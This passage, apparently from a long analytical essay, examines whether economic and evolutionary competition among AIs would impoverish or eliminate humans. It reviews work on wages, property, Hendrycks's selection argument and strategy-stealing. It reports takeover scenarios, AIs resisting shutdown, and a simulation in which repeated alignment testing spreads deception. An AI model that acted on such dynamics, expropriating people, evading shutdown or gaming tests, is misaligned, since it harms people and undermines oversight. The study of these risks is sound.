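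The AI would never pay more than 10 designs for a room, because it could clean the room itself in the six minutes it takes to make them. A person's hourly wage therefore cannot exceed the price of six minutes of AI time. The table shows this limit for an eight-hour day in two invented economies.

| | AI time is scarce | AI time is abundant |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of AI time | $20 | $2 |
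| Most a person can earn by designing all day | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| Most a person can earn by cleaning all day | $16 | $1.60 |
| Price of a day's food, water and shelter | $10 | $30 |
| Can the person live on wages? | Yes | No |

In both economies the person earns ten times as much by cleaning as by designing, so they gain by specialising in cleaning and trading. Where AI time is abundant, however, cleaning doesn't pay enough to live on, and the person needs another $28.40 a day from property or transfers. Cheap AI time lowers the most a person can earn from work, and the larger number of AIs raises the price of land.

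Barnett (2025) also argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that both sides gain from trade, but a person's gain may not buy enough calories to live on. In an economy of humans, subsistence is a floor for wages, because if they fall below it, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. If AIs can do every job, the floor is instead the cost of running an AI, which may be far below human subsistence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses. People still keep them, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

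According to Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over the old ones. That history seems to favour the optimists, but it comes entirely from a world in which no machine could do everything and production still needed people. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that nothing has yet been automated along its entire supply chain. Even for computers and electronics made in the United States, about half of the value goes to workers somewhere along the chain.

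Some work might stay human because customers want a human to do it. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, the other guest in that interview, described an experiment in which people paid real money for art prints. They valued a one-off print much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the price of the AI's print stayed the same. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers want a connection with the artist, and he thinks the same wish could support many jobs, such as that of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person. Trammell was more doubtful. He suggested that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny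 share of spending.

Patel raised a problem that matters more for survival, which is that only humans want human baristas. People can pay one another for coffee and songs, but they also have to buy food, energy and machine-made goods, and the money they spend on those leaves the human economy. Selling human services can spread income among people, but it can't bring in land or energy from AIs that have no use for those services.

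### Which resource runs short

Economists have built several models of an economy in which machines can do all the work. The models predict different wages mainly because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce.

In the most hopeful of these models, computing power is scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AIs can do any job with enough computing power, and that its supply grows without limit. An employer can hire a person or rent the computing power a machine needs to do the same work, so the wage ends up at or below the rent. The wage stays above zero because the computing power always has other uses.

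Wages in this model stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all existing computers together, and 10^54 as a possible long-run total. At the lower estimate, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second. That is about 80,000 times his figure for today's computers, but less than one part in 10^28 of the long-run total. People might keep some non-essential work, such as hospitality, indefinitely, but it would pay less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

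Even so, total wages in the model are at least as high as they were before AI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, go back to the old methods and produce as much as their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose less than that when they left, so total output would rise. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so wages cannot be lower.

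Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also uses. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. This argument gives little reassurance to people who own no land.

Trammell reaches a similar condition with a different argument in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He argues that a worker's wage need not fall when a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because if a kilowatt-hour can produce so much, its owner will be able to charge a lot for it. Adding robots is like adding people, in that each worker produces as much as before as long as factories, tools and everything else grow in proportion. The reliable way to get falling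 wages is to assume that robots substitute perfectly for people and that something else, such as land, cannot grow. Wages can also fall if robots are a better investment than the tools human workers use, because investors then stop buying those tools.

Theory also doesn't determine where wages would settle. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), calculated a low wage for one case, but Trammell argues that an equally defensible version of the calculation could give almost any wage.

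Natural resources receive only a small share of income today, so Trammell thinks it reasonable to ignore them near present conditions. The argument about competition concerns a much larger economy. Barnett writes its output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where L is labour, including AIs, K is capital, W is land, and A is the level of technology. If land earns 10 per cent of income, so that c = 0.1, then doubling labour and capital while land and technology stay fixed cuts wages by about 7 per cent. Thirty such doublings multiply the number of workers by a billion and leave wages at one-eighth of their old level. A fairly modest rate of invention could outweigh that. But in this formula land's share of income never changes. If land is hard to replace, its share grows as everything else becomes plentiful, and wages fall faster.

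Like Assadi, Barnett expects technology to stop improving at some point. He calculates that productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects wages to rise for some years after AGI arrives, then fall once inventions become hard to find. He puts the chance that wages drop below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, and makes clear that these are guesses. He does not predict that people will starve even if wages fall that far, because they might live on dividends, welfare or charity.

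### When AIs want the same land

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have modelled the change from plentiful to scarce resources, assuming that machine labour substitutes perfectly for human labour. At first, extra machines lower wages and raise capital owners' income by the same amount. Investors then build more capital, and wages can recover to their original level, although labour's share of income goes to zero. If production also needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land, wages fall and the owners of that resource receive the gains.

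The two economists then consider AIs that nobody owns and that use resources for their own purposes. These AIs multiply, become cheaper to maintain and bid up the price of land and energy, while people's physical needs stay the same. At first people notice only that everything has become more productive. Later their real incomes fall and their numbers decline. This can happen without famine if more and more couples decide that they cannot afford the space and education they want for a second child.

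Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines in the same way. Both do work, both consume resources, and each population grows when its members receive more than their upkeep and shrinks when they receive less. In the simplest version output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is a fixed amount of land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each one does, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners.

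Suppose, for illustration only, that α is one-half and that a machine does as much work as a person for a quarter of the upkeep. The two populations then settle at the levels in the table. One unit of population is the number of people the land would support without machines, and one unit of income is the upkeep of one person.

| | People own all the land | Machines own all the land |
|---|---|---|
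| Human population | 1.33 | 0 |
| Machine population | 2.67 | 16 |
| Wage a person can earn | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Land rent per person | 0.75 | 0 |
| Upkeep of a person | 1 | 1 |

A person can't live on wages whether people or machines own the land. If people own it, machines make it so productive that it supports a third more people than before, and three-quarters of their income is rent. With the same technology, humans die out if machines own the land. Better machines would lower wages further in both cases but would also raise rents.

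In the general version of the model, Korinek finds that as machines improve, human wages and human numbers both go to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- AIs have no property rights, so that people keep all income beyond the machines' upkeep
- AIs have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the things people consume
- human labour is essential for producing something that AIs cannot do without

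AIs will almost certainly have a use for energy and land, so the second condition looks unlikely to hold for long. The third fails once machines can do every job. Korinek also rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers, since machines could produce solely for other machines. If both conditions fail, humans could pay for what they need only through what they own.

Some recent papers defend the third condition. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a separate cost for automating physical work, which has often been harder for machines than thinking. If that cost stays high enough, people keep a positive share of income even with unlimited computing power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo, arguing that humans will be missed because checking what AIs have done is the true bottleneck. On this view, people would move into setting goals,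 verifying results and taking on liability.

Both papers may describe the next few decades well, but neither gives much reason for optimism about full competition. Robots improve too, and a job is safe from them only as long as it stays expensive to automate. Human checking is valuable when the customer is human, or when a court will hold a human responsible. An AI that buys from another AI may have better ways to find out whether the product works than asking a person. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also presents a detailed model of wages and unemployment, but it covers only the years to 2030.

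### Living on property

If wages no longer cover what people need, they might still live on rents and dividends, as many rich families do now. Humans would start with a great advantage, since they currently own everything.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives an example in which American billionaires spend 1 per cent of their wealth on people in other countries. If their wealth doubled 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, that 1 per cent would be enough to give $500,000 to everyone on Earth. This would take only a few years if the economy doubled every few months. However, the calculation measures wealth by how much of what humans need it can buy, and that would grow far more slowly than the economy if land and energy became more expensive.

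AIs may also have selfish reasons to respect human property. Hanson has long argued that AIs would need property law to deal with one another, and that robbing one group of owners would make all the others nervous. He compares humans in such a world to today's retirees, whom younger workers do not rob even though retirees produce little.

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet became a minor force within one or two centuries. Factories and railways replaced land as the most valuable capital, and new people owned them. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of everything, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in.

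This is still a problem for investors. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a trend towards private returns, in which the very rich can buy into AI companies that ordinary pension savers cannot. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that assumes the opposite, that everyone will have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, and concludes that shares of wealth will hardly change. But equally good advice does not help most people much if some investments are closed to them.

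Millidge adds that owners seldom know what their managers are doing, and would know even less if the managers were AIs that thought faster and could coordinate with one another. AIs would also keep some of the value they created, because no owner could tell exactly how much they were able to pay. Even if only 1 per cent of value went to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share would shrink towards zero. He thinks more than half has probably gone to newcomers historically.

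Whether people survive this dilution depends on the cost of living. Take a person whose property pays 20 times what they need to live. If the cost of living rises as fast as the whole economy, they can lose 95 per cent of their share of the economy and still cover it. Losing that much takes almost 300 rounds if they lose 1 per cent of their share each round, and five rounds if they lose 50 per cent. If the cost of living stays flat, growth can make up for the loss. Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now for a long time, while losing most of their power. In his view, long-run survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete and how much they want the resources that people need.

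Some readers of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and that revolution and land reform ended many more. The comparison is also too optimistic about humans. An aristocrat who lost his estate could get a job, and his grandchildren could become engineers, but people whose labour was worth less than a meal could not live by working if they lost their property.

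Most people also own very little. The poorer half of the world's population holds about 2 per cent of its wealth, so property would save them only if richer humans shared theirs. Owners could also lose their property by selling it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be less patient than AIs, which would offer them more for their land than another human could. They therefore suggest that survival might require a ban on selling certain resources to AIs, together with permanent rights to a flow of energy. People would live on a kind of reservation, protected from rising prices because they would already hold what they needed. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the plan works only as long as AIs do not use their power to cancel those rights.

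Taxes on AIs are another possibility. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a stage in which autonomous AIs produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources for themselves. Taxing human wages or spending would then raise too little. They treat a tax on the AIs as a harvesting problem, like managing a fishery, in which taking more now leaves a smaller stock to take from later. The best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future. Unlike fish, however, AIs might refuse to pay the tax or move away to avoid it.

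### Property rights for AIs

Humans might make their own property safer by letting AIs own some too, as the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that under present law, people and capable AIs with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch an AI off or take what it produces, so the AI has reason to strike first, and people have reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make binding contracts and sue for harm. The two sides could then start with small trades, and each would have something to lose from a fight.

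Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights conflicts with Korinek's first condition, under which people survive because AIs own nothing. His model allows mixed outcomes, in which people and machines each own some of the land and both survive, but it includes no violence or dilution. Salib and Goldstein ask what would stop AIs from taking the land by force, while Korinek asks what happens if they can buy it. A society that gave AIs property rights might avoid a war but then slowly sell them the land it lives on, unless it also banned such sales.

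The proposal also relies on enforcement. A contract protects the weaker party only if someone will make the stronger one keep it, or if the stronger one gains more from future trade than from theft. Suppose an AI could seize human property worth 100 units and discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, so that a permanent income is worth 20 times its yearly amount. If trade with people brings the AI 6 units a year, the trade is worth 120, and the AI gains more by continuing to trade. If human labour becomes less useful and the trade brings in only 2 units a year, it is worth 40, and the AI gains more from theft. Comparative advantage ensures that there is still some gain from trade, but not that the gain is larger than the value of the property the AI could seize.

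Hanson would reply that other AIs will punish the thief to protect the law they all depend on. But they could also agree on a law that protects only AIs. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native Americans could not sell full title to their land to private buyers, since only the federal government could acquire it from them. American property law still worked well for the settlers, who confidently traded the same land and borrowed against it. AIs that made a similar distinction would keep their own markets and gain the Earth, and an AI that refused to join them would give up its share.

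## Whether selection would remove the AIs that spare humans

An AI that lets people keep the Earth gives up whatever it could have made from the planet. The argument's third premise is that this loss accumulates, so AIs that spare humans fall further and further behind those that don't. Its fifth premise is that the competition lasts long enough for all the AIs that spare humans to disappear. Whether these premises hold depends largely on how much an AI loses by sparing people, how fast AIs grow or replace one another, and how long they continue to do so.

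### What selection needs

Natural selection doesn't require genes, or even living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied to AI three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970:

- variation: individuals differ in some trait
- retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones
- differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others

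Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks AIs will easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of system. Developers usually make a new system by changing an old one, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. People will also make more copies of the systems that are cheap and accurate. Hendrycks says evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

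This part of Hendrycks's case is hard to dispute because the conditions for selection are so easy to meet. He also finds them in car designs, languages and musical genres. We can conclude from them that some traits will spread at the expense of others, but not which traits or how quickly. He says the strength of selection depends on how fast AIs adapt, how much they vary and how fiercely they compete.

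To show that the theory doesn't depend on biology, Hendrycks appeals to an equation that George Price published in 1970. He describes it in words. In symbols it is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

where z is an individual's value for some trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, W is the average of w, and Δz is how much its copies differ from it in z. The part with Cov, the covariance, measures selection: it is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The part with E, an average over the population, measures changes that happen during copying.

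Suppose 50 out of 100 AIs spare humans. Each of these leaves 1.98 copies on average, and each of the others leaves 2. If copying is faithful, 99 of the next 199 AIs spare humans, so their share falls from 50 to 49.75 per cent. Now suppose someone corrects 1 per cent of the other AIs' copies so that they spare humans too. Then 100 of the 199 do, and the share rises to 50.25 per cent. A little correction can therefore outweigh a small disadvantage. But this requires someone with the authority to change the copies rivals make of themselves, and under full competition nobody has that authority.

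### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AIs

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last long.

Hendrycks expects commercial pressure to have similar effects on AI. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has all the first one's options and some other profitable ones. An AI that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. He thinks the mechanisms behind altruism in animals, such as returning favours and helping relatives, would mostly lead AIs to help one another rather than people, since humans will have little to offer AIs and little in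 common with them.

The example of the two companies is persuasive where cheating goes unpunished, though customers and partners may prefer an AI that cannot cheat. His definition of selfishness is a larger problem because it is so broad. His examples include AIs that are charming or hilarious, and AIs that automate a task and leave someone jobless. A population could be selfish in this sense and still include many AIs that keep people alive because doing so helps the AIs spread. Selection removes AIs that spare humans only if sparing them is a net disadvantage, as the argument's second premise states, and it works slowly if the disadvantage is small.

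### How fast a small cost works

Suppose that all AIs reinvest what they earn, except that some spend part of it on humans. If this lowers their growth rate by c, the odds of meeting a human-sparing AI instead of another kind shrink over a time t by a factor of

e^(−ct)

The growth shared by both kinds of AI cancels out. If holdings grow by one e-fold a year (a factor of about 2.7), an AI that spends 1 per cent of its income on people has c = 0.01, and the odds halve after about 69 years, when ct reaches 0.693.

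AIs might lose far less than 1 per cent by sparing humans. The Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and left a gap for the Earth, they would lose only that share of the light. The odds would then take about 1.5 billion years to halve, by which time the brightening Sun will probably have made the Earth uninhabitable.

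The sunlight figure appears in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It answers people who think AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will give it to you. Similarly, an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to accept even a tiny loss to spare them.

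This is a good reply to the claim about the size of the solar system, which is all he meant it to refute. He accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could easily spare the energy. Eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each run on 800 gigawatts, a very small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The argument about competition starts with some AIs that do want people alive, and they would lose very little ground by using that much energy to keep them alive. The figure is therefore reassuring about whether selection would remove these AIs, though it is still a reason to worry about indifferent ones.

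However, the figure assumes that the gap moves with the Earth, for example because collectors turn edge-on as the planet passes. If AIs had to leave open the whole band that the Earth crosses in a year, they would lose about 4 parts in 100,000 of the light, almost 100,000 times as much.

AIs might also want to take the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun holds most of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that the physical limits on computing power and memory rise with mass and energy. An AI that insisted on leaving the Sun whole would therefore give up almost all the mass nearby. Lighting the Earth artificially would take far less, because fusing enough hydrogen to replace the Earth's sunlight for a billion years would use up only about one part in 200 billion of the Sun's mass.

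| What an AI gives up | Share of income | Time for the odds to halve | Odds left when growth has used all the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large subsidy | 10% | 7 years | 0.05 |
| A small subsidy | 1% | 69 years | 0.74 |
| Light from a permanent clear band | 0.004% | 16,000 years | 0.999 |
| Light from a moving gap | 0.000000045% | 1.5 billion years | Almost 1 |

The last column starts from even odds and allows for the fact that such growth can't continue for long. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26. An economy growing at one e-fold a year would need the Sun's entire output in about 31 years. After that it would have to expand to other stars, and since nothing travels faster than light, the volume it could reach would grow at most with the cube of time. Faster growth would only bring this limit sooner. If sparing people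 slows growth by 1 per cent, the odds fall by about a quarter by the time the economy uses all the Sun's output. Differences in growth alone are therefore unlikely to remove human-sparing AIs, unless sparing people slows growth by a good deal more than that.

### While industry is still on Earth

The tiny sunlight figure applies only after AIs have moved their industry into space. Before that, the Earth provides nearly everything they use, and keeping it habitable for people could slow them down a great deal.

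Waste heat is one reason an AI that spares humans could fall far behind, since almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. If industry on the Earth's surface grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, after about nine years it would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, warming it by roughly 50 degrees Celsius. An AI that wanted to keep the climate tolerable might stop expanding at 1 per cent of that level, which it would reach after about four years. A rival that expanded to the full level would then be 100 times as large. From the moving gap alone, the human-sparing AI would take about 10 billion years to fall that far behind. It could reduce the disadvantage from limiting heat by moving its factories into space early, but the rival could do the same with more industry to build from.

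*But why would the AI kill us?* gives another reason for haste. An AI could burn plants and animals for energy to get started sooner, and its probes might then reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. By the post's estimate, made from memory, burning the living matter on a square metre releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If so, the fuel would save an AI about ten days of collecting sunlight, which would matter only if the AI were in a very close race or placed a high value on distant galaxies.

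Human-sparing AIs are therefore in most danger during the first few years of rapid growth. If they get through those years with a reasonable share of resources, the disadvantage of sparing the Earth could shrink by many orders of magnitude.

### Falling behind and dying out

An AI can lose share for a long time without coming close to disappearing. Suppose two AIs start as equals and grow about 2.7-fold (one e-fold) a year, but one of them spends 1 per cent of its income on people. After 30 years, that AI's share has fallen from 50 to 43 per cent, but its holdings have grown nearly 8 trillion-fold, so it can protect the Earth much more easily than it could at the start.

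This changes when AIs compete for fixed resources, so that one AI's gain is another's loss. Imagine that AIs bid every year for shares of the Sun's output, using what is left of the previous year's income. An AI that gives 1 per cent to people can bid a little less each time, and after about 700 rounds the odds are down to one in a thousand. How long this takes depends on how often the AIs bid. If they rebid for computers every hour, 700 rounds take about a month.

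A fixed loss of output also becomes harder to sustain as an AI's total output shrinks. In the same model, an AI that starts with half of the Sun's output and gives up only what the Earth's moving gap requires lasts about 1.5 billion rounds before it runs out. An AI that starts with a millionth of the Sun's output runs out after about 2,200. An AI that protects humans may therefore not survive long if it starts with little, even when the loss looks trivial.

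Resources can also be fixed in supply without anyone contesting them. If each AI securely holds its own star, an AI that spends part of its income on people has less for other purposes but keeps its star, so selection would not remove it. The third premise leads to elimination only if stronger AIs can outbid weaker ones for their resources or take them by force.

### Goals that never change

If every AI spared humans and passed that trait on exactly, selection would have no variation to act on. Assadi gives several reasons AIs might be able to preserve their goals. They need not age or die, so successors with other views need not replace them. Digital error correction can protect even very complex information, and if an AI's goals did drift, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further, arguing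 that AGI could allow institutions to pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The technical part of this is plausible. If three stored copies of a bit each have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion, and more copies would make failures rarer.

But exact copying also preserves existing differences. If some AIs spare humans and others don't, perfect copying prevents random drift, so selection can act on that difference undisturbed. Preserving goals would therefore save people only if nearly all powerful AIs spared humans when their goals became fixed, or if those that did could restrain the rest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the second case. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and give it the means to defend itself,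 which is the opposite of full competition.

Competition also gives AIs a reason to keep changing, since a system that learns will overtake one that doesn't. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) covers systems that retain experience, revise their own components and help to develop their successors. It describes how a local failure can become a lasting one when successors inherit it. It also lists unsolved problems, such as keeping a system safe through a series of updates and trusting evaluations when the judges are evolving too.

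An AI could avoid much of this trouble if it could improve its skills without changing its goals. It could then adopt whatever methods worked for its rivals, as in Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, and its only disadvantage would be the resources it gave up directly by sparing people.

### Breeders with foresight

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AIs meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but think that the evolution of AI so far is closer to the domestication of animals. Breeders can look ahead and choose docile, obedient animals as parents of the next generation. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AIs. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures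 and on who controls reproduction.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. They think AI that can evolve in the Darwinian sense may appear soon.

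Boudry considers this alarm premature. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* calls the selection methods that AI developers use today domesticated evolution, because people define the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. In a discussion of the essay, Boudry also mentions computer viruses and worms, which have been spreading and changing since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet. This is evidence that self-copying programs do not necessarily take over. But human experts were far more intelligent than the viruses they fought, an advantage they would lose against AIs that could redesign themselves.

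Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. Statistics support this, since a million tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A system that acted a trillion times could still fail up to about 3 million times.

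Selection can also favour systems that are good at passing the tests. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled populations whose beliefs differ in how well they score on an alignment test and in how good their actual effects are. Repeated testing could make deceptive beliefs universal in a population. The result comes only from a simulation, but the same thing could happen wherever a system can score well on a test without having the quality the test is supposed to measure.

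More foresight might make this worse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution, Lamarckian evolution (in which offspring inherit what their parents learned) and evolution directed by the agents themselves. It concludes that AIs able to guide their own improvement may sooner adopt whatever behaviour a mistaken objective rewards, without correcting the objective.

Hendrycks considers the objection about breeders in an appendix to his paper. He argues that competition largely determines what people choose to breed, so he sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. A breeder who has to win races will breed fast dogs, whatever temperament he prefers. Hendrycks goes too far in nearly dropping the distinction. Buyers want tame dogs, so competing breeders have kept most dogs tame for thousands of years. But his point is stronger when both the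 breeders and their customers are AIs, because then nobody in the market needs to care whether the product is safe for people.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute associated with *Evolvable AI*, the paper's main recommendation is that people must keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. All these proposals require someone to be in charge. Human foresight is therefore a good reason to doubt the argument's first premise, that full competition will arise, but it offers little protection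 once such competition has begun.

If the AIs had foresight, one that spares humans would see that it was losing ground and could delay other uses of its resources or look for allies. But foresight would be just as useful to an AI that wants the Earth for itself.

### Whether one expansionist lineage is enough

Arnold's argument needs only one lineage of AIs that wants to spread. MIRI's essay gives good reasons to expect at least one. Some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. If a company built an easygoing AI that did little, that company or a competitor would then build a more profitable one. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might create a hard-working one to serve it.

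Such a lineage still needs time to take over. If it starts with a billionth of all resources and its growth rate exceeds everyone else's by 0.01 a year, it needs about 2,100 years to match the rest. If its only advantage is the light from the Earth's moving gap, it needs about 46 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe.

Chance can also eliminate a new variant while it is rare. In a standard result from population genetics, a single new variant with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of establishing itself, so one with a 1 per cent advantage fails about 49 times out of 50. Chance is weaker protection against AIs than against genes, since an intelligent AI can plan for its own survival, and others like it may appear repeatedly.

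A more serious problem is that an AI that spares humans may have other interests that slow its growth more. A growth-maximising agent, which wants expansion for its own sake, reinvests everything, while an AI that also likes art or pure mathematics might devote half its income to them. The growth-maximiser's growth rate is then higher by about 0.5 a year, so it can go from a billionth of all resources to an equal share in about 41 years. AIs with any interests besides growth could lose ground in this way, and the Earth would then lose their protection.

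People might also survive if just one AI wants them alive and can keep control of the Earth, whatever the other AIs want.

### How long good times last

The fifth premise requires the competition to continue until no people are left. This is hard to imagine because for two centuries economies have grown quickly and most people's lives have improved. Hanson's "This Is the Dream Time" (2009) and a recent post on the "Darwinian honeymoon" warn against relying on that experience.

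Hanson calls the present age of surplus the "dream time". It could end once growth reached its physical limits. Energy use would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years if it grew 2 per cent a year, or in 31 years if it grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year. Both periods are short compared with the roughly 10,000 years since farming began.

Once the surplus ended, resources would be fixed and the repeated bidding described above could begin, but this alone would not kill anyone. The bidding would have to go on for hundreds or thousands of rounds to remove the AIs that spare humans, or far more if sparing humans took very few resources. An agreement or a conquest could end the bidding at any time.

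But ending the competition late might not help. Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors value, so if they eventually stop and choose a future, they will choose it according to their changed values. If only one AI in a thousand still spared humans by then, the others might make a lasting peace in which humans did not survive.

*The Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why life might improve just before this kind of trouble. A growing system at first uses the agents that already exist, and the easiest way to use them is to give them some of what they want. These benefits stop when the system later switches to something that works better.

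The post illustrates this with chickens. Their wild ancestors numbered perhaps tens of millions in the jungles of Southeast Asia. After people domesticated them, the population rose to about a billion by 1700, and most of them had extra food, shelter from predators and room to roam. Someone judging by that trend in 1700 would have been very optimistic about the future of chickens. But farmers kept them uncrowded because disease would have killed them if they were packed together. Antibiotics, vaccines and feed with added vitamin D removed that obstacle, and factory farming followed.

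This warning is sound. If human lives would have improved since 1800 whether or not something was going to displace people later, the improvement is little evidence for or against displacement. But the post also treats being outcompeted as the default outcome unless something unprecedented prevents it, and one analogy cannot establish that. Chickens are also a poor model of extinction, since more than 20 billion are alive today because people want to eat them.

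The post acknowledges the most important difference between the two cases, that humans still control the AI systems they are building, while chickens never had any power over people. Human power has also grown more steadily than human welfare, which probably fell for a time after the rise of farming. Power is therefore a better reason for hope than rising living standards, as long as people use it before they hand most of it to AIs.

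## Whether AIs that value people can compete on equal terms

An AI that spends half its income on art falls behind a growth-maximising agent because it does so while both are still growing. It could instead reinvest everything now and make its art later. If an AI that cares about people can wait in the same way, its values need not put it at a disadvantage.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made this idea an explicit premise. He supposed that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that its holders can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

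The name "strategy-stealing assumption" comes from the mathematics of games. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be second and follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works because the players' positions are alike apart from who starts. Christiano's assumption needs a similar symmetry between agents with different values.

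If a utilitarian AI, which wants as much happiness as possible, competed with a paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of an AI with a worthless goal, both would need energy, factories, computers and defences. The utilitarian could dig the same mines and bargain just as hard. The two would behave differently only at the end, when they used their resources to make happy minds or paperclips. If they started with equal resources, each should end up with about half.

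Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that values people could spread through space almost as fast as one that doesn't. He imagined two civilisations sending out probes that copy themselves. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" only want to spread. Like the Locusts, the Eudaimonians can travel as fast as possible, and they can create their happy people after claiming the most distant galaxies within reach. Their probes need extra instructions, but a probe must carry a vast amount of data anyway, and Shulman guessed that the addition might slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days late at close to the speed of light.

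### What selection rewards

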